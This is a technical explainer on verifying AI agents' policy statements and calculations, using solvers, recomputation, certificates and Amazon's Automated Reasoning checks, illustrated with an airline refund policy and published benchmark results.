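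*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) translates English sentences into signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals and continuous values to temporal logic. It distinguishes vagueness, where information is missing, from ambiguity, where a sentence has several meanings. "Refund the customer promptly" is vague because it gives no deadline, while "the airline cancelled the flight" is ambiguous for a return trip because the trip has two flights. The system first detects missing information and asks the user for it. If it then finds ambiguity, it generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, compares them with the original sentence and asks the user about the difference.

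The system detected vagueness and ambiguity with 90.9% average accuracy, and in a human evaluation it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements. On two benchmarks, it beat the previous best system by 12.6 to 13.9 percentage points in formula accuracy. Some of that gain presumably comes, as intended, from the extra information in the user's answers.

A clarified sentence can still become a wrong formula. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a signal $x_2$ must decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when another signal, $x_1$, first exceeds 0.2. The user has answered questions about both the amount and the starting time. The final formula is

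$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

Here $F$ means "at some time in the interval" and $G$ means "throughout the interval". Under Fang and colleagues' semantics, the 30 seconds run from time zero, so if $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula places no condition on $x_2$ between seconds 100 and 130. The formula also requires $x_2$ to be *below* 0.5 rather than to decrease *by* 0.5. The user's answers had settled both points, but the formula doesn't match them, so somebody has to test the formula as well as the sentence.

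### Testing the formula

Some tests need no knowledge of the policy. One is to look for contradictory rules. Suppose the airline has these two:

$$\text{insured} \wedge \text{covered\_reason} \rightarrow \text{refund} \qquad\qquad \text{cabin} = \text{basic\_economy} \rightarrow \neg\text{refund}$$

If we ask a solver whether both rules can be true, it will return "yes", perhaps giving as an example a business-class booking to which neither applies. To find the conflict, we also have to require that the conditions of both rules hold at once. For an insured customer who is ill and has a basic economy ticket, the solver then finds no assignment that satisfies both rules. A checker based on entailment would approve both "you are owed a refund" and "you are not owed a refund" for this customer, because the premises can't all be true and every conclusion therefore follows from them.

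A related test finds rules that can never apply. For each rule, we ask the solver for a booking to which it applies, and if there is none, the rule is dead. Suppose somebody adds an exception for gold members who have flown part of a trip, but places it inside the bracket that follows "$\neg\text{flown}\,\wedge$". No booking can satisfy both conditions, so the exception has no effect, and nothing in normal operation would reveal this.

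The policy owner can also name an outcome that must never occur and check whether the rules allow it. AWS offers this kind of analysis for its policy language, Cedar. If a policy lets users view resources they own, the solver can check every possible request to see whether anyone other than the owner could view one. The airline could similarly check whether "may_cancel" could ever be true for a flown booking.

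None of this shows that the formula matches the policy, so a person also has to judge concrete cases. The solver can generate bookings close to the boundary of the rule, and someone who knows the policy decides each one, preferably without seeing the formula's result. The table below starts from an ordinary booking, an uninsured economy return trip bought three days ago. The customer hasn't flown, both flights are running, and her plans have changed. Each row makes a small change to this booking.

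| Alteration | Person's decision | Error in the formula that this case exposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Reversing the 24-hour comparison |
| Booked exactly 1,440 minutes ago | Allow | Writing $<$ in place of $\le$ |
| Airline cancelled the return flight | Allow | Writing "all" in place of "any" |
| Business class | Allow | Omitting the business-class ground |
| Insured, and the customer is ill | Allow | Omitting the insurance ground |
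| Insured, plans changed | Refuse | Ignoring the reason |
| Uninsured, and the customer is ill | Refuse | Ignoring the insurance record |
| Business class, outbound leg flown | Refuse | Omitting the flown condition |

The last column comes from *mutation testing*, which measures whether a set of cases is good enough to catch errors in the formula. We make one small change to the formula at a time and see whether at least one case gets a different verdict. If none does, the cases would also miss the same error in the real formula. For instance, raising the limit from 1,440 to 1,500 minutes changes none of the eight verdicts. A solver can find a booking for which the original and changed formulas give different verdicts, such as one made 1,441 minutes ago, and that booking becomes the ninth case. If the solver proves that no such booking exists for a change, that change didn't alter the formula's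 meaning and can be ignored.

Mutation testing can miss omissions, because it only alters what is already in the formula. If the translator left out the business-class ground, there is nothing to mutate, and nothing leads the solver to generate a case about it. A person can find such omissions with a clause-by-clause coverage check, writing next to each clause of the policy the part of the formula that expresses it. Any clause left without a formula was omitted, while any part of the formula that matches no clause is either something the translator invented or an assumption, such as $0 \le m$, that deserves a comment. The check is slow, but it would have caught the cancellation rule that included only the 24-hour ground.

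### Google's verifier for CEL

In August 2026, Google released a tool that runs several of these tests on rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, accepts CEL rules that decide which requests to admit. The tool translates a rule into logic and passes it to Z3. The announcement, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), includes a rule whose author assumes that every request uses either a low port or a high port (a port is a number that identifies a service on a machine):

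`request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`

The symbol `||` means "or". When a developer tests whether the rule holds for every input, the tool gives port 81 as the counterexample. The 944 ports from 81 to 1024 match neither half. A developer who tested only ports 80, 443 and 8080 would have found the gap only because 443 happens to fall in it.

Whether to close the gap depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to refuse some requests should fail a test that requires it to hold for all inputs. Changing 80 to 1024 would make the rule pass the verifier's test, but it would then be true for every port and never refuse anything. The test makes sense for a list of cases that should leave nothing out. If the airline had one refund rule for bookings up to 24 hours old and another for bookings over 48 hours old, the test would find that neither rule covers the day in between.

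Google's tool can also check whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original. One example allows ports 80 and 443 in production only:

`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

An agent shortens it to

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

Because `&&` ("and") binds more tightly than `||`, the new rule also allows port 443 outside production, and the verifier reports that case. Another example tests an outcome that must never occur. The author assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds a privileged request to production that the policy allows, because an earlier line lets such requests through without checking for approval or an administrator.

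The tool returns "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function it cannot translate. Google claims that every reported violation is therefore a real bug in the rule, but the announcement gives no independent measurements. After an inconclusive result, the developer has to check the rule by other means. The tool also limits how deeply it examines nested data, so a "Verified" result on such data may hold only up to the chosen depth.

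The port example contains another discrepancy. Google's description defines a low port as "under 80", but the formula also accepts port 80. The verifier cannot detect this because it receives only the formula.

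## Checking calculations

When a rule defines an amount with a formula, the most direct check is to recompute it. The agent supplies the inputs and the formula, separate code does the arithmetic, and the checker compares the result with the agent's figure.

### Recomputing a refund

So far we have assumed that the airline returns everything the customer paid. Suppose it now keeps a cancellation fee of 15 per cent of the fare and refunds taxes in full. For a fare of $412.60 and taxes of $38.25, the refund in dollars is

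$$412.60 - 0.15 \times 412.60 + 38.25 = 412.60 - 61.89 + 38.25 = 388.96$$

In Python, the calculation takes a few lines:

```
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP
fare, taxes = Decimal("412.60"), Decimal("38.25")
fee = (fare * Decimal("0.15")).quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
refund = fare - fee + taxes    # 388.96
```

The `decimal` module works with decimal digits, as a person does on paper. Without the quotation marks, Python would first convert each amount to a binary approximation.

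If the agent swaps two digits and proposes $389.86, the checker rejects it. The comparison should cover the message to the customer as well as the refund call. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), on simulated customers for testing agents, has a single failure category for wrong amounts, wrong amounts told to the customer, and refunds sent to the wrong destination. A checker that checks only the amount would miss a wrong destination.

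How much the check catches depends on where the inputs and the formula come from. If the agent supplies both, the check catches only arithmetic errors. If the check reads the fare and taxes from the booking record, it also catches a fare that the agent copied wrongly. The safest design is for the airline to write the formula once and have the agent pass only the reservation number. Even then, the agent may have to choose between formulas. In *τ²-Bench*, compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, so if the agent treats a delay as a cancellation, recomputation will confirm twice the right amount.

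### When the checker shares the misreading

A developer could easily read the rule as a fee of 15 per cent on everything the customer paid. The refund would then be

$$0.85 \times (412.60 + 38.25) = 383.2225$$

or $383.22 after rounding, which is $5.74 too little. If the agent and the checker both use this formula, their figures agree to the cent and the checker approves the wrong refund. It would also reject the correct one. This can easily happen when the same model writes the agent's formula and the checker's, or when two people work from the same ambiguous sentence.

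*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks that test whether systems apply written rules correctly, and reports errors of this kind in published reference programs. In one tax benchmark, the form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, and the reference program kept the negative number. It therefore calculated a refund of $387, but following the form gives $703 of tax owed. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

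A correct total can also hide two errors. In another tax case, the law allows an exemption of $2,000 for the taxpayer, Alice, and another for her dependent father, Bob. The reference program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, so it still got the correct total of $4,000. A checker is more likely to find such errors if it compares the steps too. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) does this for tax returns that language models compute, comparing the most important lines of the main form with the output of a conventional tax engine. For a refund, the checker can compare the fare, the fee and the taxes separately.

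Comparing steps doesn't help if both sides misread the policy in the same way. To catch that, a person has to use the policy to work out the correct answers to test cases, as with the cancellation rule. At least one test ticket must include taxes, because the two refund formulas give the same result without them. Widely used reference programs need such tests too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the medical calculators behind a well-known benchmark. One was a misspelled field name, `liver_diease`, which removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

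### Units, ranges, totals and rounding

Some checks don't need a second copy of the formula. If each number carries its unit, a program can reject a calculation that adds dollars to cents or treats "15 per cent" as 15, an error that would make the fee $6,189. Checkers can also mishandle units and number formats. Xiao and Cai found a scorer that deleted decimal points before reading amounts, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected the answer. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with no change to their answers.

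A range check requires the refund to lie between zero and the $450.85 the customer paid. It would stop a refund of $38,896, which the agent might propose if it mistook cents for dollars. A check on totals requires the refund and the fee to add up to the amount paid. The misread formula passes both checks, since $383.22 + $67.63 is also $450.85. A test that changes an input can catch the error. If the taxes rise by one dollar, the refund should rise by one dollar, but under the misread formula it rises by only 85 cents.

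Rounding needs its own rule. On a fare of $412.70, the 15 per cent fee is $61.905. Rounding half a cent up gives $61.91, but Python's `decimal` module by default rounds a half to the nearest even digit, which gives $61.90. The airline also has to decide when to round. For three passengers at this fare, rounding each fee up before adding gives $185.73, while rounding once at the end gives $185.72. A checker that uses a different convention from the payment system will reject correct refunds because they differ by a cent.

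Floating-point arithmetic causes a related problem. Most programming languages store fractions in binary by default, and binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot represent one third. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. Checks usually allow for small differences, but the tolerance has to suit the task. MedCalc-Bench allows 5 per cent for calculators based on equations, a tolerance that would accept the misread refund because it is only 1.5 per cent too low. For money, counting whole cents or using decimals is better, because the check can then require exact equality.

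Rounding can also break programs whose results aren't amounts. LEDA is a library of algorithms for graphs and geometry. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, recall that most of LEDA's geometric algorithms were incorrect in their first release, because floating-point errors invalidated basic geometric tests. The developers switched to exact computation.

### Certificates

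Some answers take too much work to compute twice. The program that produces such an answer can attach a *certificate*, extra data that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a program that claims to have factored 8051 can supply the factors 83 and 97, and one multiplication confirms the claim. But for well-chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method can find the factors in practice on ordinary computers.

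A certificate can also show that an answer is the best possible. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program claims that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, and adds the numbers 4 and −5 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

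Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18.

The same idea works for costs. Suppose the airline has to rebook at least ten stranded passengers, at least two of whom need direct flights. A direct seat costs $300 and a connecting seat $200. With $x$ direct seats, $y$ connecting seats and costs in hundreds of dollars, the problem is

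$$\text{minimize } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \ge 10, \quad x \ge 2$$

The agent proposes $x = 2$ and $y = 8$, at a cost of 22. The checker can easily confirm that this plan meets both constraints. To prove that no plan is cheaper, the agent supplies the multipliers 2 and 1. Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives

$$2(x + y) + x \ge 2 \times 10 + 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 3x + 2y \ge 22$$

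Every permitted plan therefore costs at least $2,200. The checker only has to confirm that the sum matches the cost and that neither multiplier is negative, since a negative multiplier would reverse its inequality. If the constraints and the cost are linear and fractions are allowed, every problem that has a cheapest plan also has such multipliers. If only whole numbers are allowed, the best bound that multipliers can prove can be lower than the cost of the cheapest plan, though here the two are equal.

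A solver can reach the same conclusion without multipliers. The checker gives it both constraints together with $3x + 2y < 22$, and the solver reports that no values satisfy all three. *ORSMT* (2026) certifies optimality this way, up to a declared margin. The airline then has to trust the solver, whereas checking multipliers takes only a few additions and multiplications. *ModelEquivBench* (2026), a benchmark of optimization models that language models write, separates finding a certificate from accepting it. The search may use a solver, but the verifier recomputes everything in exact fractions and ignores what the solver reported.

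Even a short checker can omit a condition. Abdulaziz and colleagues describe a checker for *matchings*, which are sets of pairs in which nothing appears twice, such as passengers paired to share hotel rooms. The program being checked supplied a matching and a certificate that no larger one existed. When researchers tried to verify the checker formally, they found that it never tested whether the pairs were allowed. A checker for the rebooking problem would have the same flaw if it compared only costs. Eleven connecting seats also cost $2,200, but they leave two passengers without the direct flights they need.

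The answer "no solution exists" also needs a certificate. When a solver finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, anyone can check them by substitution. If it finds none, it can supply a *proof of unsatisfiability*, which derives a contradiction from the conditions in small steps. For instance, "refund or voucher" and "no refund" give "voucher", which contradicts a third condition, "no voucher". According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), early proofs of this kind were very easy to check but much harder to produce. Most modern solvers write a more compact form that is easy to generate but takes more work to check.

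A certificate of lowest cost applies only to the problem as written. If the agent leaves out the constraint $x \ge 2$, it can prove that ten connecting seats for $2,000 are optimal. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) looks for such mistakes by changing the inputs, as in the test with one extra dollar of tax. For example, needing more seats should never make the best plan cheaper, so a model in which it does must be wrong. A test fails only if the result moves in the forbidden direction by more than a small tolerance, which keeps rounding from causing false alarms.

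Li and Hai's tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of formulation error. An earlier method, which flagged a model if its result changed by less than a set threshold, also flagged 54.9% of the correct ones. Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind miss some errors. For example, if a unit error makes a price wrong by a constant factor, raising the price still raises the cost, so a test that changes only that price does not detect the error.

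### Choosing a tool

Plain code is enough when all the inputs are known, as they are for a single refund. A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas instead of numbers, can tell whether two formulas agree for *every* input. With $F$ for the fare and $T$ for the taxes, it would reduce the difference between the misread formula and the correct one to

$$0.85(F + T) - (0.85F + T) = -0.15T$$

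This shows that the misreading costs the customer 15 per cent of the taxes on every ticket. However, such a system normally ignores rounding and may cancel $n/n$ without recording that $n$ must not be zero.

An SMT solver is more useful when the question involves ranges, conditions or rounding. For example, a computer algebra system treats "the fare minus 15 per cent" and "85 per cent of the fare" as identical. The airline can ask a solver whether they still agree after rounding. If $f$ is the fare in cents, the fee rounded half up is

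$$\left\lfloor \frac{15f + 50}{100} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The solver would find a counterexample such as $412.70. Rounding the fee first leaves $350.79 of the fare, while rounding 85 per cent of the fare gives $350.80.

A solver may also return "unknown", which means that it has neither found a counterexample nor shown that there is none. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the control of moving systems, where a language model proposes a certificate that a system will never enter an unsafe region. One of the four conditions to verify contained a cosine. Two solvers didn't support cosines, a third needed limits on the variables that the problem didn't provide, and a fourth timed out after 30 seconds. The condition was true, though, and LLM2Cert later proved it in the proof assistant Lean.

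The solver dReal can also return "δ-sat", which means a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution. Cao and colleagues treat that answer as inconclusive too. Before treating "unknown" as a refusal, an airline can limit the range of fares, split the question into cases or try another solver.

Sometimes there is no written formula to check against, only answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses language models to write small sets of Python checks from such examples. On answers to competition mathematics problems, the best set reached an F1 score of 80.1, where 100 means it never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The same set scored 74.8 on answers from a different model. Such checks can flag suspicious answers, but they are a poor substitute for recomputing the answer when a formula exists.

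### Errors that remain when code does the arithmetic

Language models are still unreliable at long sums when they don't run code. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning digits or mishandling a carry. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. An airline can prevent both kinds of error by always running the code and passing the result directly to the refund call.

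Chat assistants also get shorter calculations wrong. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five assistants on 500 everyday problems in October 2025, and the assistants answered between 45% and 63% correctly. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation for 33%. When asked for the balance on $50,000 after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly, ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65 instead of $53,892.27. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the result displayed by an online calculator, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs the calculator.

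For strong models, running code may add little accuracy. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve 436 textbook problems by writing and running Python. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored highest, at 97.6%. Models that could write working code scored within about three percentage points of their accuracy without code. The remaining errors included mixed units in long calculations and formulas that didn't apply under the stated conditions.

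Code shows the method used, which isn't always the one the model describes. One pollution problem in the same study required a particular set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 claimed to use them but computed with a different set. Similarly, a refund script might have a comment reading "fee on fare only" above a line that multiplies the total. A checker should therefore test what the script computes. The code may also contain only the last step of the reasoning. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, found that a small model rewarded mainly for correct answers reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the final computation.

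Many errors that look like bad arithmetic come from using the wrong formula or input. When Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's formula to the prompt, GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Most of the remaining errors came from taking the wrong values from the patient's record or from imprecise arithmetic.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, makes a similar point about a competition on company accounts. The competition recorded a "calculation error" when a system found the reported figure but gave the wrong corrected one. For one of the three accounting rules, the correct answer in all 110 published practice cases was the reported figure with its sign reversed, so there was no sum to get wrong. At least 11 of one joint winner's 12 "calculation errors" and at least 12 of the other's 13 fell under that rule. The argument assumes that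 the unpublished test cases follow the same pattern, which seems likely.

An airline that logs every wrong refund as a calculation error could end up trying to fix the agent's arithmetic when the agent is misreading bookings. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, checks separately for errors in the formula, inputs, units, arithmetic and rounding. It uses a language model for each check, but code can do the arithmetic check exactly.

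## Checking statements against a written policy with a solver

An agent can calculate a refund correctly and still misstate the rules to the customer. The sentence "You are insured, so you can cancel" contains no amount to recompute, so the checker must determine whether the conclusion follows from the airline's policy and the facts in the sentence. An SMT solver can do this with two short queries.

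### Testing a claim

To test a claim, we ask the solver whether the policy, the premises and the claim's negation can all be true together. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds values that make them all true, and "unsat" if it proves that there are none, in which case the claim follows. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for beginners, distinguishes this query from one that contains the claim instead of its negation. The second query shows only whether the claim could be true.

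It is easy to ask the wrong question. If we give the solver the cancellation rule, "insured" and "may cancel", it answers "sat", because an insured customer who is ill may cancel. That shows only that *some* insured customers may. In Python, with the solver Z3 and one true-or-false variable per condition, the right query looks like this:

```
from z3 import *
flown, recent, airline_cancelled, business, insured, covered, may_cancel = Bools(
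    "flown recent airline_cancelled business insured covered may_cancel")
policy = may_cancel == And(Not(flown),
    Or(recent, airline_cancelled, business, And(insured, covered)))
s = Solver()
s.add(policy, insured, Not(may_cancel))  # policy, premise, negated conclusion
print(s.check())                         # sat: the claim does not follow
```

The values that the solver finds describe a counterexample, like the insured passenger whose plans have changed.

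The "theories" in the solver's name let it handle numbers. A theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤ but leaves the values of the variables open. Without one, the solver would treat "booked 23 hours ago" and "booked within the last 24 hours" as unrelated statements. If $m$ is the number of minutes since booking, the theory of whole numbers lets the solver derive $m \le 1440$ from $m = 1380$.

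### Four verdicts from two queries

Let $M$ be the policy in logic, $P$ the premises in the agent's message and $C$ its conclusion. The checker tests whether $M$, $P$ and $C$ can all be true together, and then whether $M$, $P$ and $\neg C$ can. The two results give four possible verdicts.

| Can $C$ be true? | Can $C$ be false? | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid | "You have flown one leg, so you can't cancel." |
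| No | Yes | Invalid | "You have flown one leg, but you can cancel because you are in business class." |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable | "You are insured, so you can cancel." |
| No | No | Impossible | "Your one ticket is in both economy and business class, so you can cancel." |

The last row requires no separate query. The conclusion $C$ is either true or false in any case that fits the policy and the premises. If it can be neither, no such case exists, so the premises contradict the policy or themselves. A checker that tested only whether $C$ can be false would approve the claim about the double ticket.

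"Satisfiable" here means that the conclusion is possible but not guaranteed. The name is slightly confusing, because valid claims are satisfiable too. Separating "satisfiable" from "invalid" is useful to the agent because an invalid message contradicts the policy, whereas a satisfiable one usually leaves out a condition, such as the reason for cancelling.

### LINC and Logic-LM

The solver needs formulas, but agents write English. Two systems from 2023 had language models do the translation for logic puzzles.

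*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to translate the premises and conclusion of each puzzle into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". The theorem prover Prover9 then returns "true", "false" or "uncertain". The system makes ten translations of each puzzle and takes the most common result. With GPT-4, it was right on 72.5% of FOLIO, a set of puzzles in fairly natural English. GPT-4 reasoning step by step in text scored 75.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

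The two methods made different mistakes, however. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for reasoning in text. But it found only 60% of the "true" and "false" answers, while reasoning in text found 75%. Olausson and colleagues found that translations often lost information but rarely added anything false. In one puzzle, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The translation left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover answered "uncertain".

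If the translation omits a fact about the customer, the solver can derive less and will tend to reject correct answers. Omitting a condition from a rule lets the solver derive more. For example, if an airline's cancellation rule were translated without the condition "not flown", the solver would approve cancellations that the policy forbids.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) added a repair loop. When the solver couldn't read a formula, the model received the error message and tried again. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, this raised the share of puzzles whose formulas the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%. Accuracy on those puzzles went from 80.4% to 79.9%, so the loop made more formulas readable but not more likely to be correct.

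Both systems translate the rules again for every question, which leaves nobody a chance to review them first.

### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a commercial service that translates the policy once, in advance, and then translates each answer separately. The service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), is part of Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for applications built on language models.

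ARc splits the policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes types, variables and rules for them. If a declaration contains an error, ARc returns the error to the model, which repairs the declaration. Different passages may use different names for the same thing, so ARc compares the variables and merges those that seem to have the same meaning. A wrong merge could, for example, treat the hours since booking and the hours until departure as the same variable. The result is a *policy model*. A 274-page document produced one with 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

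The rules may use numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options, but not "for all" or "there exists". An and colleagues argue that policies written for people rarely need such complex statements. Because of this restriction, "at least one flight is cancelled" has to be a single true-or-false variable for the airline's return trips. A language model sets that variable from the text of the conversation, and the solver gets no data on the individual flights.

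People can then *vet* the policy model. A program checks it for unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules in logic or in structured English, which ARc generates from fixed templates so that no language model can misstate a rule. They can also write test questions and answers, each with the verdict they expect. If a test fails, either the policy model or the translation of the test may be wrong. ARc therefore also uses a solver to generate test cases directly from the policy model. These cases don't pass through a language model, so if a reviewer disagrees with a result, the policy model must be wrong.

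To check an answer, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, their accuracy depends most on the description attached to each variable. If the description of a variable for months of service reads only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24.

ARc then uses a solver to compare the translations. The confidence in a pair of premise $P$ and conclusion $C$ is

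$$\text{confidence}(P, C) = \frac{\text{number of translations } T \text{ with } T \models (P \Rightarrow C) \text{ and } T \not\models \neg P}{\text{number of translations}}$$

where $\models$ means "entails". A translation counts in favour of the pair if it entails "if $P$, then $C$". The extra condition excludes translations that rule out $P$, because "if $P$, then $C$" is automatically true whenever $P$ is false. Differences in form don't matter, so "at most 24 hours" agrees with "not more than 24 hours". If two models conclude that the customer may cancel and the third concludes that she may not, the two readings get confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc gives a definite verdict only if all three translations agree.

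LINC compared the verdicts of its translations rather than the formulas, which can hide disagreement. Suppose one model translates "You are insured, so you can cancel" correctly and another writes "uninsured" by mistake. Both versions are satisfiable, since an uninsured customer may also have grounds for cancelling, so a vote on verdicts would be unanimous. *LEANGUARD* (2026), on checking agents' tool calls, cites later work that trains a separate model to detect such mistranslations.

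Comparing formulas still misses any error that all three models share. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* presents another safeguard, in which a model generates concrete instances of a problem and a solver tests the general formula against them. This resembles testing a formula on individual bookings, except that the model also writes the instances and may repeat its misreading in them.

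Besides the four logical verdicts, ARc has one for translations that disagree, one for text that the policy's variables can't express, and one for input that is too long or complex. For a valid, invalid or impossible claim, ARc also lists the rules responsible for the verdict. For a satisfiable claim, it gives one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. If the translations disagree, it shows two of them and a case in which they differ.

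A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, ARc may return "valid" for the claim. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so an application should check that list before treating the answer as approved.

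ARc also treats a statement's premises as true. It classifies "You booked an hour ago, so you can cancel your unflown trip" as valid even if the customer booked last week. The feedback includes the premises, so the airline can compare them with the booking record before it sends the message. The airline has to build that check itself, along with any mechanism for blocking messages, because ARc only reports its findings.

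### A worked example: the park admission

An and colleagues demonstrate ARc on an invented policy for a park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, and any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting price with credits, each worth $1, which they buy in packs of five at $0.60 each. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on what they spend.

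A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." Without credits, the price is

$$1.1 \times (0.6 \times 37.50 + 10) = 1.1 \times 32.50 = 35.75$$

She is 35 cents short. If she uses credits, her discount drops to 25% and the price before tax rises to

$$0.75 \times 37.50 + 10 = 38.125$$

But each credit replaces a dollar and costs only 60 cents. With $n$ credits, she spends

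$$1.1 \times (38.125 - n + 0.6n) = 1.1 \times (38.125 - 0.4n)$$

Credits can cover at most half of $38.125, or about $19.06, so she can use 5, 10 or 15 credits. With 10, the total is $37.54, which is too much. With 15, she pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, and tax brings the total to $35.3375, so she can visit the park and have about six cents left.

All three models translated the exchange the same way. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and she has $35.40, and the conclusion is that she can't enter. The solver found one scenario where she has 15 credits and gets in, and another where she has no credits and doesn't, so the verdict was "satisfiable" and ARc did not approve the answer.

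She can afford the visit, so the expected verdict is "invalid". The solver gives a weaker one, apparently because the policy model treats the number of credits as an open value. Her question is whether *there exists* a number of credits that makes the visit affordable, and ARc's rules can't use "there exists". The solver therefore finds that the answer depends on how many credits she uses, although she is free to choose that number.

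Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. They calculated $35.75, then dismissed the credits because using them lowers the discount, without working out the price with them. Newer models may well avoid this mistake.

### Results on the main test

An and colleagues measured ARc's reliability on an extended version they made of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. Their version has 563 items with answers already labeled, 377 as valid and 186 as invalid. They ran every item three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. They used automatically translated policy models that no human had vetted.

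They compared ARc with other methods, including language-model judges based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several sampled answers.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
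| ARc, no repeated translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Model judge, three unanimous votes | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Model judge, one vote with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

*Precision* is the share of approvals that were correct, and *recall* is the share of valid answers that the method approved. The "soundness rate" is An and colleagues' own measure:

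$$\text{soundness rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

Soundness here is a measured frequency, unlike soundness in logic, and a checker can raise it by abstaining. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Even approving everything would give a score of 67%, because only 558 of the 1,689 decisions concerned answers that weren't valid. ARc wrongly approved 10 of those 558, a false positive rate of 1.8%. But it approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

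An and colleagues say they prefer their measure to precision because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. This is useful for a company estimating how many errors to expect. But a passenger who has just read an approved answer wants to know whether that answer is right. Precision is closer to what she needs, although it also depends on how many of the submitted answers are correct.

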